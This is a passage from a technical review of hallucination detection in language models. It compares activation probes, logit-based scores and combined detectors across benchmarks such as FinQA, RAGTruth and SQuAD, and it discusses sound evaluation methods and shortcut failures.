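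| Qwen2.5 7B | Semantic entropy | 78.5 | 80.2 | 74.1 | 80.7 |
| | Activations, question only | 87.3 | 83.3 | 82.2 | 84.0 |
| | Activations, question and answer | 94.0 | 88.4 | 87.1 | 87.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Semantic entropy | 76.1 | 75.5 | 57.9 | 76.8 |
| | Activations, question only | 83.9 | 83.0 | 74.7 | 79.6 |
| | Activations, question and answer | 88.8 | 86.0 | 75.9 | 83.1 |

The question-only detector beat semantic entropy in 11 of the 12 cases, although semantic entropy requires several complete answers. Including the answer raised the detector's score by 1.2 to 6.9 points, or 4.4 on average. With the answer, the detector also beat HaloScope in 10 of the 12 cases. That count may not be reliable, because two of the HaloScope scores for Qwen match those for Gemma on the same datasets to two decimal places, which looks like a copying error.

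Alnuhait and colleagues found something similar with a classifier that averages the activations of all the question's tokens. On questions from Google searches, its accuracy averaged 73.9% across 15 models, compared with 50% for guessing. The average was 77.0% with the answer included, and still 68.7% when they removed the last three tokens of the question.

A classifier that can predict failure before the question is complete may be recognising the topic or type of question, and some types are harder for every model. Alnuhait and colleagues checked for this by training the same classifier on Llama-2-7B's word embeddings, the vectors the model looks up before the first layer. On medical questions, accuracy fell from 72.9% to 52.3%, and they concluded that question difficulty played no part. But averaged word embeddings record little more than which words occur in the question, and difficulty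 often depends on how the words combine. A separate text encoder, trained on the questions and the same labels, would have been a stronger control.

Their results on MMLU, the general exam questions, also look too good. For nearly all the models, accuracy was above 90% from the question alone, and for several it was higher than with the answer included. Alnuhait and colleagues counted a response as correct only if it matched the reference answer exactly, so a classifier might do well by recognising questions whose reference answer is a long phrase that few models would reproduce word for word.

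Neither group tried the obvious output-level alternative, the entropy of the model's distribution over the first answer token. The activations at the last question token also produce the logits for that distribution, so its entropy is available at the same moment without another forward pass. It is unknown how much of the early warning this entropy already contains.

The two studies also differ on pooling. For TriviaQA questions, Bhatnagar and colleagues got the best results from the last token, which beat the average across tokens by at least 1.1 AUROC points. On Llama-3-8B, Alnuhait and colleagues got 75.9% accuracy with the average and 71.0% with the last token when the answer was left out. When they included the answer, the last token did better, with 81.7% against 79.4% for the average.

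### Using many tokens and layers at once

If useful information is spread over tokens and layers, a detector that uses all of them should do better than one that depends on a single vector. Measured gains over well-fitted probes have been modest so far. Bhatnagar and colleagues tried a small transformer in place of pooling, and it raised AUROC by only 0.8 points over the best pooled version.

Miyazato and colleagues combined layers by training one logistic regression per layer and ranking the regressions on validation data. They added the regressions one at a time until the combined AUROC stopped improving or they reached ten. A final logistic regression then weighted the outputs. The table compares this combination with the best single layer.

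| Dataset | Generator | Best single layer | Combined layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG-MM | Llama 3.2 11B | 0.857 | 0.860 |
| CRAG-MM | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.863 | 0.864 |
| CRAG-MM | Pixtral 12B | 0.818 | 0.817 |
| MMMU-Pro | Llama 3.2 11B | 0.845 | 0.860 |
| MMMU-Pro | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.737 | 0.762 |
| MMMU-Pro | Pixtral 12B | 0.801 | 0.826 |

On CRAG-MM, combining layers made almost no difference, while PCA had added about ten points. On MMMU-Pro, a set of exam questions with images, it added 1.5 to 2.5 points. But that test set had only about 173 questions, and scores varied by 2 to 6 points between repeated runs. The layers probably contain much the same information, as expected in a residual stream.

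By contrast, combining detectors that use the outputs of individual attention heads (the parallel units within an attention block) raised AUROC by about 3 to 7 points in five of the six cases. A single head's output is a small part of what a layer computes, so the other heads have more to add.

ACT-ViT uses every layer and every answer token together. Fabrizio and Guy, in *Detecting LLM Misbehaviors from the Inside Out*, explain that the activations of one response form a grid, with tokens along one side and layers along the other. Each point in the grid holds an activation vector, much as each pixel in a digital image holds several colour values. ACT-ViT therefore processes the grid with a vision transformer, a network designed for images. Activation sizes differ between models, so a separate linear map for each model first converts the activations to a common, smaller size.

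ACT-ViT, a detector that applies a vision transformer to activations, outperformed ordinary probes when trained on answers from instruction-tuned Llama, Mistral and Qwen models to questions from HotpotQA, TriviaQA and two other datasets. In a second experiment, the vision transformer was trained without one of the language models and then frozen, and only a new linear map was trained for that model. ACT-ViT again beat a probe trained on the model's activations. Since the linear map is as simple as a probe, the improvement must come from patterns that the frozen network had learned from the other models. This is evidence that activations have regularities across tokens and layers that a single vector does not capture. It is not evidence that the logits lack this information, because ACT-ViT was compared with other activation-based detectors.

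### Sparse features

Individual entries of an activation rarely have a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an activation as a weighted sum of a few directions, called features, from a very large set. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept. *HalluSAE* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2026) applies sparse autoencoders to Gemma-2-9B, whose activations each contain about 3,600 numbers. The autoencoders have 131,072 features per layer, of which only about 30 are active at a time.

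HalluSAE looks for the layers where wrong answers diverge from right ones. At each layer, it measures how far an answer's features are from the average for correct answers. The difference in this distance between wrong and right answers was close to zero up to layer 22, then grew about twentyfold between layers 23 and 35 and levelled off. Activations generally get larger in later layers, which could account for part of that growth.

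Within those layers, HalluSAE scores each feature by its direct effect on the logits:

$$C_i = s_i \, w_i \cdot (W_{\text{wrong}} - W_{\text{correct}})$$

Here $s_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, $w_i$ is its direction in the residual stream, and the two $W$ terms are the unembedding columns of the wrong and the correct token. If "Paris" is correct and "Lyon" is wrong in the two-number example above, a feature with direction (0, 1) and strength 2 has a score of 2, because it raises the logit of "Lyon" by 2 and leaves the logit of "Paris" unchanged. HalluSAE keeps the 100 features with the largest average scores on the training data and fits a logistic regression to them.

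Chen and colleagues trained it on 1,440 answers from HaluEval, a hallucination benchmark, and tested it on 360. Its AUROC was 0.929, compared with 0.844 for HaloScope and 0.791 for SAPLMA. Random features scored 0.63 when taken from all layers and 0.71 when taken from layers 23 to 35. Features chosen by their effect on the logits scored 0.85 from all layers and 0.93 from layers 23 to 35. The exact values are somewhat uncertain, because the full system's accuracy is 82.8% in the main results and 85.6% in an ablation.

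In these ablations, the features that worked best were those with the largest effects on the logits. We would expect the opposite if the useful signal never reached the logits. One feature was most active when the model gave "1993" as the year, which can be detected from the output alone. However, the logits combine the effects of all the features, while the autoencoder lists them separately, so it may make existing information easier to use without adding any. Chen and colleagues did not fit the same logistic regression to the ordinary activations of layers 23 to 35, or to the logits, so the benefit of separating the features remains unmeasured.

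### What a probe may be responding to

Probes could detect that the model failed to recall a fact, that the question is obscure, or that the answer is of a kind that is usually wrong. To try to separate some of these possibilities, Luo and colleagues trained probes on 12 models and four question-answering datasets. They then blocked attention to the key words of the question, such as "South Carolina" and "capital", so that no later token could use them, and checked whether the probes' predictions changed.

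The probe's verdict flipped for some answers, which suggests that the probe had depended on information flowing from the question to the answer. Luo and colleagues call these answers question-anchored, and they call the ones whose verdict stayed the same answer-anchored. Blocking random words of the question had very little effect.

Two further experiments supported the distinction between question-anchored and answer-anchored answers. The first replaced the key words in correctly answered questions with those from another question, so that the answer no longer fitted. This changed the probe's prediction much more often for question-anchored answers than for answer-anchored ones. The second removed the question and gave the model only the answer, which hardly changed the probe's estimates for answer-anchored cases. Question-anchored answers were also more often correct and tended to be about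 better-known people and things.

How the cases divide depends partly on the definition used. A probe's verdict flips easily if its estimate was already close to the threshold, so some question-anchored cases may just be borderline ones that any disturbance would flip. The random-word experiment makes this less likely to be the whole explanation.

The distinction also improved detection. Luo and colleagues trained one probe for each kind of answer and used a third to weight the two. On Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, this beat a single probe by 1.8 to 4.4 points of AUROC on the four datasets. Two ordinary probes combined in the same way gained at most 2.3 points and sometimes did slightly worse than a single probe, so most of the improvement came from specialising the probes.

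They also compared the single probe with simple logit scores, the mean and the minimum over the answer. The table gives AUROC in points.

| Generator and dataset | Better of mean and minimum logit | Activation probe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, PopQA | 85.4 | 88.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, TriviaQA | 70.9 | 77.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, HotpotQA | 61.3 | 82.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, Natural Questions | 56.5 | 70.2 |
| Mistral-7B, PopQA | 87.1 | 87.4 |
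| Mistral-7B, TriviaQA | 77.3 | 81.7 |
| Mistral-7B, HotpotQA | 68.1 | 83.2 |
| Mistral-7B, Natural Questions | 57.9 | 73.6 |

On PopQA, which asks simple questions about people and things of varying fame, a single-logit score that needs no training was nearly as good as the probe. On HotpotQA, the probe led by 15 to 21 points. Some of that lead comes from training, as the LOS-Net results showed, and some from information that a single logit leaves out.

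The answer-anchored signal may not be unique to the generator. If a probe's prediction stays the same when the question is removed, the probe is using properties of the answer's text, which another model might also detect. The question-anchored signal is more likely to exist only in the generator's activations, because it may reflect whether the generator retrieved the fact.

Neither activations nor logits necessarily help detect confident errors. Bhatnagar and colleagues write that their detector can find cases where the model lacks knowledge, but not mistakes in reasoning or errors learned from incorrect training data. They expect this limit but did not measure it, because they did not label the errors by cause. If they are right, activations may estimate the generator's uncertainty better than the usual logit scores do, but they share the main weakness of those scores, which is missing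 confident errors.

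## Do activations add anything once the logits are in the detector?

Most of the comparisons so far test an activation probe against a separate logit score, so they don't measure how well a detector with both inputs would do.

### Why separate scores are not enough

The result of combining two detectors depends on how often they make the same mistakes. A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose a detector's scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) among correct answers, and another with the same spread among wrong ones. The detector's separation is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, and its AUROC is

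$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{\text{separation}}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $x$. The $\sqrt{2}$ appears because AUROC compares two random answers, and the difference between two independent scores has a standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$ times that of one score.

Let the logit score have separation $a$ and the probe separation $b$. Let $r$ be the correlation between the two scores among answers of the same kind, correct or wrong. The best weighted sum of the scores then has a separation $D$, where

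$$D^2 = \frac{a^2 + b^2 - 2rab}{1 - r^2}$$

If the logit score has an AUROC of 0.70 and the probe 0.80, then $a$ = 0.74 and $b$ = 1.19. The combined AUROC also depends on the correlation between the two scores. With no correlation, $D$ is 1.40 and the combined AUROC is 0.84. With a correlation of 0.6, $D$ is 1.19 and the combined AUROC is 0.80, so the logits add nothing to the probe.

Rearranging the formula shows where the gain comes from:

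$$D^2 = b^2 + \frac{(a - rb)^2}{1 - r^2}$$

The second term is the logits' contribution, and it is zero when $a = rb$. In the example, this happens at a correlation of 0.62. Above that point, the combined AUROC rises again, back to 0.84 at a correlation of 0.9, because the combined detector gives the logit score a negative weight to subtract noise that the two scores share. A high correlation therefore does not prove that one of the scores is redundant.

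The gain also depends on which detector is added to which. At a correlation of 0.6, the logits add nothing to the probe, but the probe adds 0.10 to the logits. A combined detector can always use the probe alone, so a probe that beats the logit detector must add at least the size of its lead, provided that the combining classifier is well fitted. When the probe is the weaker detector, comparing their separate scores doesn't show whether it would add anything. A probe at 0.70 could add 0.04 to logits at 0.80, or nothing.

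The gain also shrinks as the logit detector gets better. *Predictive accuracy of risk factors and markers* (Austin and Steyerberg, 2012) simulated medical risk models and found that a new marker improved accuracy less when the existing model was more accurate. Likewise, under the formula, adding an uncorrelated probe with an AUROC of 0.80 raises a logit detector's AUROC by 0.14 if it starts at 0.70, but by only 0.02 if it starts at 0.95.

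### A test with both inputs

In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) trained detectors on output signals, on activations and on both. The test questions came from FinQA and TAT-QA. Each came with an extract from a company filing, and the model had to find the right figures and usually calculate something from them, such as a percentage change. Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B reasoned step by step and ended with a single number. A program marked the number as correct if it was within 2% of the reference answer, allowing for differences in scale such as 0.12 and 12%.

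The detector had four output-level signals:

- the mean log-probability of all generated tokens;
- the mean log-probability of the final answer's tokens;
- the lowest log-probability among those tokens;
- P(True), which the model produces when a second prompt shows it the question and its own answer and asks whether the answer is true or false. The score compares the logits of "True" and "False".

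Wang combined these signals using three classifiers: a logistic regression, a logistic regression on the signals' ranks, and gradient-boosted trees. Wang reports whichever of the three did best on the full set of answers, a choice that slightly favours the outputs. The probe was a logistic regression on the activations two-thirds of the way through the network, averaged over the generated tokens. Wang fixed this layer in advance, then later tried every layer and found that the choice had lowered AUROC by at most 0.013. The last detector, a stack, combined the probe with the four output signals.

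| Dataset and generator | Best log-probability | P(True) | Four outputs combined | Probe | Probe and outputs | Added by activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinQA, Qwen3 | 0.605 | 0.692 | 0.705 | 0.786 | 0.794 | 0.089 |
| FinQA, Llama 3.1 | 0.705 | 0.703 | 0.749 | 0.764 | 0.792 | 0.043 |
| FinQA, Gemma 2 | 0.651 | 0.657 | 0.724 | 0.776 | 0.796 | 0.072 |
| TAT-QA, Qwen3 | 0.649 | 0.725 | 0.735 | 0.732 | 0.752 | 0.017 |
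| TAT-QA, Llama 3.1 | 0.654 | 0.726 | 0.758 | 0.751 | 0.781 | 0.023 |
| TAT-QA, Gemma 2 | 0.588 | 0.696 | 0.704 | 0.733 | 0.714 | 0.010 |

The last column is the stack's score minus the combined outputs' score. Activations added 0.04 to 0.09 on FinQA and 0.01 to 0.02 on TAT-QA. With Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 on TAT-QA, the probe alone scored slightly lower than the outputs, but adding it to them still raised the score.

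Wang gives intervals only for the probe's lead over the combined outputs, not for these differences. On FinQA that lead was 0.08 for Qwen3 and 0.05 for Gemma 2, with 95% intervals above zero, and 0.02 for Llama 3.1, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.03. On TAT-QA the probe and the outputs were statistically indistinguishable. The gains on FinQA are therefore fairly secure for Qwen3 and Gemma 2, while those on TAT-QA could be due to chance. TAT-QA had only 1,138 questions, and with Gemma 2 the stack did worse than the probe alone, although an ideal combination would do at least as well.

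The results for Llama 3.1 on FinQA show the effect of shared errors. The formula predicts an AUROC of 0.84 if the probe and the combined outputs are uncorrelated. The stack reached 0.79, which would correspond to a correlation of about 0.5.

### Confident answers

Output scores should be weakest on confident errors, so Wang also tested the detectors on confident answers alone. The model answered each question eight more times with random sampling, and an answer counted as confident if all eight attempts agreed with it. On FinQA, about 82% of Qwen3's answers were confident, compared with 36% of Llama 3.1's. Of the confident FinQA answers, 15% to 23% were wrong, depending on the model.

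| Dataset and generator | Wrong answers in test | Best single output | Four outputs combined | Probe | Probe's lead over best single output (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinQA, Qwen3 | 1,137 | 0.615 | 0.646 | 0.766 | 0.151 (0.125 to 0.178) |
| FinQA, Llama 3.1 | 329 | 0.550 | 0.540 | 0.701 | 0.151 (0.098 to 0.201) |
| FinQA, Gemma 2 | 861 | 0.624 | 0.646 | 0.755 | 0.131 (0.101 to 0.160) |
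| TAT-QA, Qwen3 | 74 | 0.629 | 0.642 | 0.687 | 0.058 (−0.034 to 0.118) |
| TAT-QA, Llama 3.1 | 44 | 0.587 | 0.617 | 0.708 | 0.121 (−0.011 to 0.205) |
| TAT-QA, Gemma 2 | 72 | 0.593 | 0.602 | 0.684 | 0.091 (0.002 to 0.164) |

On FinQA the probe also beat the combined outputs by 0.120, 0.161 and 0.109, again with intervals above zero. Wang reports no detector that combines the probe with the outputs for confident answers, so this part of the study only compares the two. But a combined detector should do at least as well as the probe alone, so activations should add at least about 0.11 there.

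Output-based detection got worse partly because only unanimous answers were selected. Agreement between repeated answers measures the model's output confidence, so this selection removed much of the variation that the log-probabilities could have used. The probe's score had a rank correlation of only 0.28 to 0.48 with agreement, and its performance fell less. The comparison is still realistic, because confident errors are the ones that an output-based filter lets through.

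On the remaining answers, where the models were unsure, the probe led the combined outputs on FinQA by 0.07 for Qwen3 and by 0.02 for the other two models, but the intervals for those two included zero. On TAT-QA, the combined outputs led for all three models. Activations therefore helped mostly on confident answers.

Wang also sorted the confident errors on FinQA by cause. In the largest group, 38% to 53% of the errors, the model found all the right figures but calculated the wrong result. The probe separated these errors from confident correct answers with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.74, compared with 0.50 to 0.56 for the combined outputs. Bhatnagar and colleagues had expected their own activation detector to miss reasoning mistakes, but these results suggest that a probe can find at least some of them. The other cause of confident errors that Bhatnagar and colleagues named was false information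 in the training data, which hardly arises on FinQA because the filing contains the figures.

The practical gain depends on the model. If people could check 20% of all FinQA answers, they would find 45% of Qwen3's errors using the probe's ranking and 38% using the combined outputs' ranking. For Llama 3.1, they would find 38% with either. Wang also split the checks between the two rankings, but with 20% of answers checked, this found at most 1.8 percentage points more errors than the probe's ranking alone, with intervals that included zero. So on FinQA, adding activations to the outputs helped much more than adding outputs to the activations.

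These results suggest that activations contain information that four summary numbers leave out, but they don't show that the full logits lack it. When Wang tried other layers, the probe's AUROC on FinQA levelled off about two-thirds of the way through the network and stayed level to the last layer. Since the full logit vector almost completely determines the last layer's state, a detector trained on all the logits might match the probe.

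### When the baseline includes the text

A probe may work partly by recognising difficult types of question, as Alnuhait and colleagues' classifier might have done. A classifier that reads only the text could do the same. Wang found signs that probes do this. In a pilot with 800 questions, a probe on an untrained, randomly initialised copy of Qwen3 still had an AUROC of 0.625. A probe that read only the last token of the prompt, before the model started answering, reached 0.70 to 0.73 on confident FinQA answers.

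In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) used a baseline with five groups of inputs: the identity of the answer, its surface form (such as its length), its text, the prompt's text, and confidence signals (token log-probabilities, entropy and the agreement between repeated answers). They trained one logistic regression on each group and another to combine the five scores. The extended detector only added a sixth score, from a probe at 70% of the network's depth.

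They tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on two cybersecurity tasks. In one, the model had to give the catalogue identifier of a described attack technique or software weakness, and a response counted as an error if it contained an identifier that didn't exist. The other was a multiple-choice test.

| Task and generator | Baseline | Probe | Both | Gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers, Qwen2.5 | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 (0.0006 to 0.0028) |
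| Identifiers, Llama 3.1 | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 (0.0014 to 0.0075) |
| Multiple choice, Qwen2.5 | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 (0.0189 to 0.0389) |
| Multiple choice, Llama 3.1 | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 (0.0447 to 0.0751) |

All four intervals are above zero, so activations improved even this broad baseline. But the probe's score on its own poorly predicted the size of the gain. It was highest on the identifier task, where the gain was smallest. For Qwen2.5, the identifier strings alone gave an AUROC of 0.983, partly because the same identifiers could occur in both the training and the test data. An AUROC that high left almost no room for improvement.

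The gain from activations also depended on how much of the response text the baseline included. In the multiple-choice test, the baseline initially contained only the text of the chosen option, but Llama 3.1 often wrote an explanation as well. When Li and colleagues added the full response, the baseline's score rose from 0.7465 to 0.7689 and the gain from activations fell from 0.0596 to 0.0387. About a third of the original gain had come from text that any classifier could use. Removing the confidence signals increased the gain from activations but made the complete detector worse, so a large gain can be a sign of a weak baseline.

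Garg proposes dividing such a gain by the headroom, the difference between the baseline's performance and the best performance the full input would allow. Nobody knows that maximum for these tasks, but if we assume it is a perfect AUROC of 1, the gain from activations was 14% of the headroom on the identifier task for both models. On the multiple-choice test, with the full response in the baseline, it was 16% for Qwen2.5 and 17% for Llama 3.1. The gains are nearly the same relative to the headroom, although they differ greatly in absolute terms.

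### Combined detectors without a full ablation

Many other detectors use both activations and output signals. *HaluNet* (2025) combines token log-likelihoods, entropy and one layer's activations, partly because models can be confident when they are wrong. That is a good reason to try the combination, but measuring what the activations add requires an ablation that retrains the detector with only the output signals.

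*HALLUSHIFT* (Dasgupta, Nath and colleagues, 2025) did part of this. Its detector measures how much a token's activations change between one layer and the layer two steps later, using the Wasserstein distance (the work needed to turn one distribution into another) and the cosine similarity (which depends on the angle between two vectors). It does the same for attention, averages the results over the tokens, and adds features based on token probabilities. A small neural network turns these features into a score. The table gives AUROC in points on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

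| Wasserstein distances | Cosine similarities | Token probabilities | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | 81.51 |
| No | Yes | No | 80.85 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 84.55 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 88.51 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 89.93 |

In Dasgupta and colleagues' ablation, adding token probabilities to the internal features gained 5.4 points. They report no version with only the probabilities, so we can't tell how much the internal features as a whole add to them. Adding just the cosine similarities to the other two groups of features gained 1.4 points. That difference could easily be chance, because the test set was a quarter of TruthfulQA's 817 questions, or about 204.

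They also compared HalluShift with a trained detector that uses only token probabilities computed by another language model. HalluShift was much more accurate on dialogue (0.88 against 0.66), slightly more accurate on summaries (0.99 against 0.98) and less accurate on question answering (0.92 against 0.95). The two systems differ in much more than their access to activations.

*HADEMIF* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines two networks. One works like a decision tree and uses output features such as entropy, the gap between the top two probabilities, and the similarity of three responses to the same prompt. The other is a small neural network that uses activations. The tree estimates the probability of a hallucination, and this estimate sets how strongly the other network's output changes the generator's logits. The main purpose is calibration, so that answers with a stated confidence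 of 70% are right about 70% of the time. With Llama-2-7B, the average gap between confidence and accuracy on short answers fell from 0.118 to 0.070.

Zhou and colleagues varied the size of both networks, the layer and several settings, but they never removed either network. Their AUROC results use only the tree's score, which does not take activations as input. With LLaMA-7B, the tree reached 0.772 on Natural Questions and 0.843 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.740 and 0.836 for perplexity. This comparison measures the benefit of combining several output features. Even a proper ablation would have left open whether inner-layer activations add anything to the logits, because the activations in this system come from just before the logits and contain nearly the same information as the full logit vector.

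In 2025, Wang and colleagues compared features from different stages of the generator's computation. Their "ablation study" tested each feature by itself. With Llama-2-7B on HaluEval, a classifier using the last layer's activations was right 76% of the time, while one using the best logit feature was right 54% of the time. On news summaries, the figures were 74% and 63%. The comparison is uneven because an activation contains thousands of numbers and a logit feature at most a few dozen. The logit features also required access to the generator's inner layers, since they were computed at every layer. A classifier with all the features reached 87% on HaluEval when it examined four tokens at a time, but Wang and colleagues didn't test a version without the activations.

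Adding activations can make a detector worse. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes a detector with 33 engineered features that don't require the generator's activations. On RAGTruth responses from Mistral-7B, its token-level scores ranged from 0.770 to 0.833. With activations from four layers added, they ranged from 0.748 to 0.793. This drop is better evidence of overfitting than of the paper's conclusion that the activations do not encode the signal its features capture, because a classifier that could ignore the activations would have lost nothing. Adding them increased the number of inputs from 33 to more than 16,000, and Miyazato and colleagues had found that compressing activations raised a probe's AUROC by about 0.1.

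### How to run a sound test

*One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers*, a paper on medical prediction, recommends comparing a baseline with the same baseline plus the new input, as Hewitt and colleagues do. For activations and logits, the test could compare a detector that uses logits with one that uses both.

1. **Split the data by source.** Put all questions about one document in the same part of the data, and use the same split for both detectors. Wang found that splitting TAT-QA by question, which lets a document appear in both training and test data, raised AUROC by up to 0.03. That is more than activations added on TAT-QA.
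2. **Choose the layer without the test data.** Fix it in advance, or select it within the training data.
3. **Build a strong baseline.** Include a detector trained on the full probability distribution, such as LOS-Net, and one that reads the text. None of the studies with both inputs described here used a full-distribution detector.
4. **Reduce the activations to one score.** Train a probe on part of the training data and use it to score the rest, rotating until every training answer has a score from a probe that did not see it. Otherwise the probe's scores look almost perfect on the training data, and the combined detector relies on them too much.
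5. **Use the same kind of classifier for both detectors.** They should differ only in whether they receive the probe's score. Putting a constant in place of raw activations, as in the method of Hewitt and colleagues, would still be uneven, because a classifier can overfit thousands of noisy numbers but not a constant.
6. **Calculate the interval with a paired bootstrap.** Draw documents at random from the test set, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the original. Calculate both AUROCs on that sample and subtract. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval.
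7. **Report the gain by confidence level.** Define the levels in advance, and give the number of wrong answers in each.

The gain from adding activations can depend considerably on the classifier. Li and colleagues kept the activations and the baseline the same but replaced the logistic regression in their probe with a small neural network. The gain for Qwen2.5 on the multiple-choice test fell from 0.029 to 0.0045, with an interval that included zero.

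Pairing matters because the same samples are easy or hard for both detectors, so much of that variation cancels when one AUROC is subtracted from the other. Suppose each AUROC has a standard error of 0.012 and the two have a correlation of 0.8 across samples. A measured gain of 0.02 then has a margin of error of about ±0.015. Treating the AUROCs as independent would widen the margin to ±0.033, too wide to distinguish the gain from noise.

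Neither of the two strongest studies carries out the whole procedure. Li and colleagues give paired intervals for the gain but do not divide the answers by confidence. Wang divides them but gives no interval for the gain and no stacked result for confident answers. Wang has published the scores for individual answers, though, so other researchers could calculate at least some of the missing intervals without rerunning the models.

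## Does the advantage survive new data and fairer tests?

Wang and Li and colleagues trained and tested each detector on the same kind of question. But in practice, people apply detectors to text that differs from the training data, and a probe can score well on data like its training set without having learned anything about hallucination.

For example, it can do this by learning the topic. Suppose a generator answers 90 of 100 geography questions correctly, but 40 of 100 chemistry questions. A probe that only detects whether a question is about chemistry would have an AUROC of 0.77 on the combined set and 0.5 on either subject alone. If another generator were better at chemistry than at geography, the probe would do worse than chance on that generator's answers.

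A probe can also score well because of how a benchmark was built. Some benchmarks pair each correct answer with a false one written by a model such as ChatGPT. The false answers may differ in length, vocabulary or phrasing, and activations contain information about all of these. In real use, the same model writes both the right and the wrong answers, so these differences may disappear. Wang's results avoid this problem because the tested models wrote all the answers.

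### Task type in RAGTruth

*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) identifies a topic shortcut in RAGTruth. The paper examines ReDeEP, a leading detector that measures how much the generator attends to the source and how strongly its feed-forward networks influence its output. The table gives ReDeEP's AUROC for each task and for all tasks together. The last column is the score of a rule that flags every business description and nothing else.

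| Generator | Business descriptions | Question answering | Summaries | All tasks | Task type alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.395 | 0.636 | 0.577 | 0.732 | 0.712 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.668 | 0.650 | 0.534 | 0.818 | 0.809 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.508 | 0.597 | 0.559 | 0.753 | 0.708 or 0.728 |

Dubanowska and colleagues give two values for Llama 3. For every generator, AUROC is higher on all tasks together than on any single task. This is possible because pooled AUROC also compares answers from different tasks. Llama-2-7B wrote 450 of the test answers, apparently 150 per task, and the published scores imply that 123 of its business descriptions and 103 of its other answers contained hallucinations. Of the pairs that AUROC compares, 48% consist of a hallucinated business description and a correct answer from another task, while only 27% come from the same task. A detector can rank the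 pairs in that 48% correctly just by giving business descriptions higher scores than other answers.

The task type is easy to recognise from activations. The prompts for business descriptions contain data in JSON, a structured text format. Dubanowska and colleagues trained a logistic regression to recognise those prompts from Llama-2-7B's last-layer activations, and it reached an AUROC of 1.0. In published results for Llama-2-7B, SAPLMA scored 0.704 and a probe trained to predict semantic entropy scored 0.714, both suspiciously close to the simple rule's 0.712. This doesn't prove that every probe relies on the task type.

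### From RAGTruth to SQuAD

To see whether detectors work on new data, Dubanowska and colleagues trained or tuned them on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. The generators answered from the passages, and Llama-3-70B judged the answers against the reference answers. The table shows the AUROC for Llama-2-7B. The random forest combines many decision trees, and the sparse-feature classifier uses features from a sparse autoencoder.

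| Detector | RAGTruth, all tasks | RAGTruth, single tasks | Trained on RAGTruth, tested on SQuAD | Trained and tested on SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.795 | 0.638 to 0.690 | 0.514 | 0.686 |
| Random forest | 0.699 | 0.523 to 0.682 | 0.503 | 0.658 |
| Sparse-feature classifier | 0.711 | 0.618 to 0.711 | 0.485 | 0.668 |
| SAPLMA | 0.749 | 0.548 to 0.596 | 0.552 | Not reported |
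| ReDeEP | 0.732 | 0.395 to 0.636 | 0.516 | 0.516 |

All five detectors were close to chance on SQuAD when trained or tuned on RAGTruth. In the opposite direction, the first three scored between 0.45 and 0.50.

These drops have more than one cause. SAPLMA already scored below 0.60 on individual RAGTruth tasks, so most of its drop from 0.749 to 0.552 comes from losing the task-type shortcut. It had little hallucination signal to transfer. Logistic regression had more signal to lose, since it scored at least 0.638 on each task.

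However, the drop on SQuAD may be smaller than it looks. Many of the reported AUROCs for logistic regression equal its average recall over the two classes, which is what the calculation gives when its input is a yes-or-no verdict instead of a continuous score. The sparse-feature classifier likewise has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 wherever it flagged every answer. If a detector still ranked SQuAD answers correctly but its threshold no longer suited them, an AUROC calculated from verdicts would not reflect the correct ranking. SAPLMA's AUROCs do seem to come from continuous scores, because they differ from 0.5 even where it flagged every answer.

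The labels also meant different things in different datasets. In RAGTruth, people marked unsupported passages in long answers, while in SQuAD a model checked short answers against a reference. Dubanowska and colleagues acknowledge that detectors may transfer better between particular pairs of datasets or under a narrower definition of hallucination. Their results support only the conclusion that a detector with a good overall score on RAGTruth may not work on other datasets, or even on each of RAGTruth's own tasks.

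### Answers written to be wrong

In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) looked for shortcuts created by the way benchmarks are built. They tested 22 detection methods on Llama-3.3-70B with six datasets, and a few of those methods on 11 other models.

They call four of the datasets "teacher-forced", meaning that the correct and the false answer appear in the prompt. In the usual sense of the term, they use teacher forcing on all six datasets, including the two they call "live-generated", RAGTruth and HaluBench. They object to the origin of the text, arguing that when somebody else supplies a false answer, the activations partly reflect how well that text matches the model's training data, and not whether the model was uncertain.

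They measure the shortcut with a control called TxtEmb, which compares an answer with the reference answer by word overlap, giving rare words more weight. If a detector's AUROC is less than 0.05 above the control's, they treat the detector's result as a possible artefact. The table shows some of their results for Llama-3.3-70B.

| Method | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | HaluBench | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
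| DRIFT (differences between layers) | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| SAPLMA | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| HaMI | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| Classifier on log-probability statistics | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Mean log-probability | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Word-overlap control | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.77 | Not applicable |

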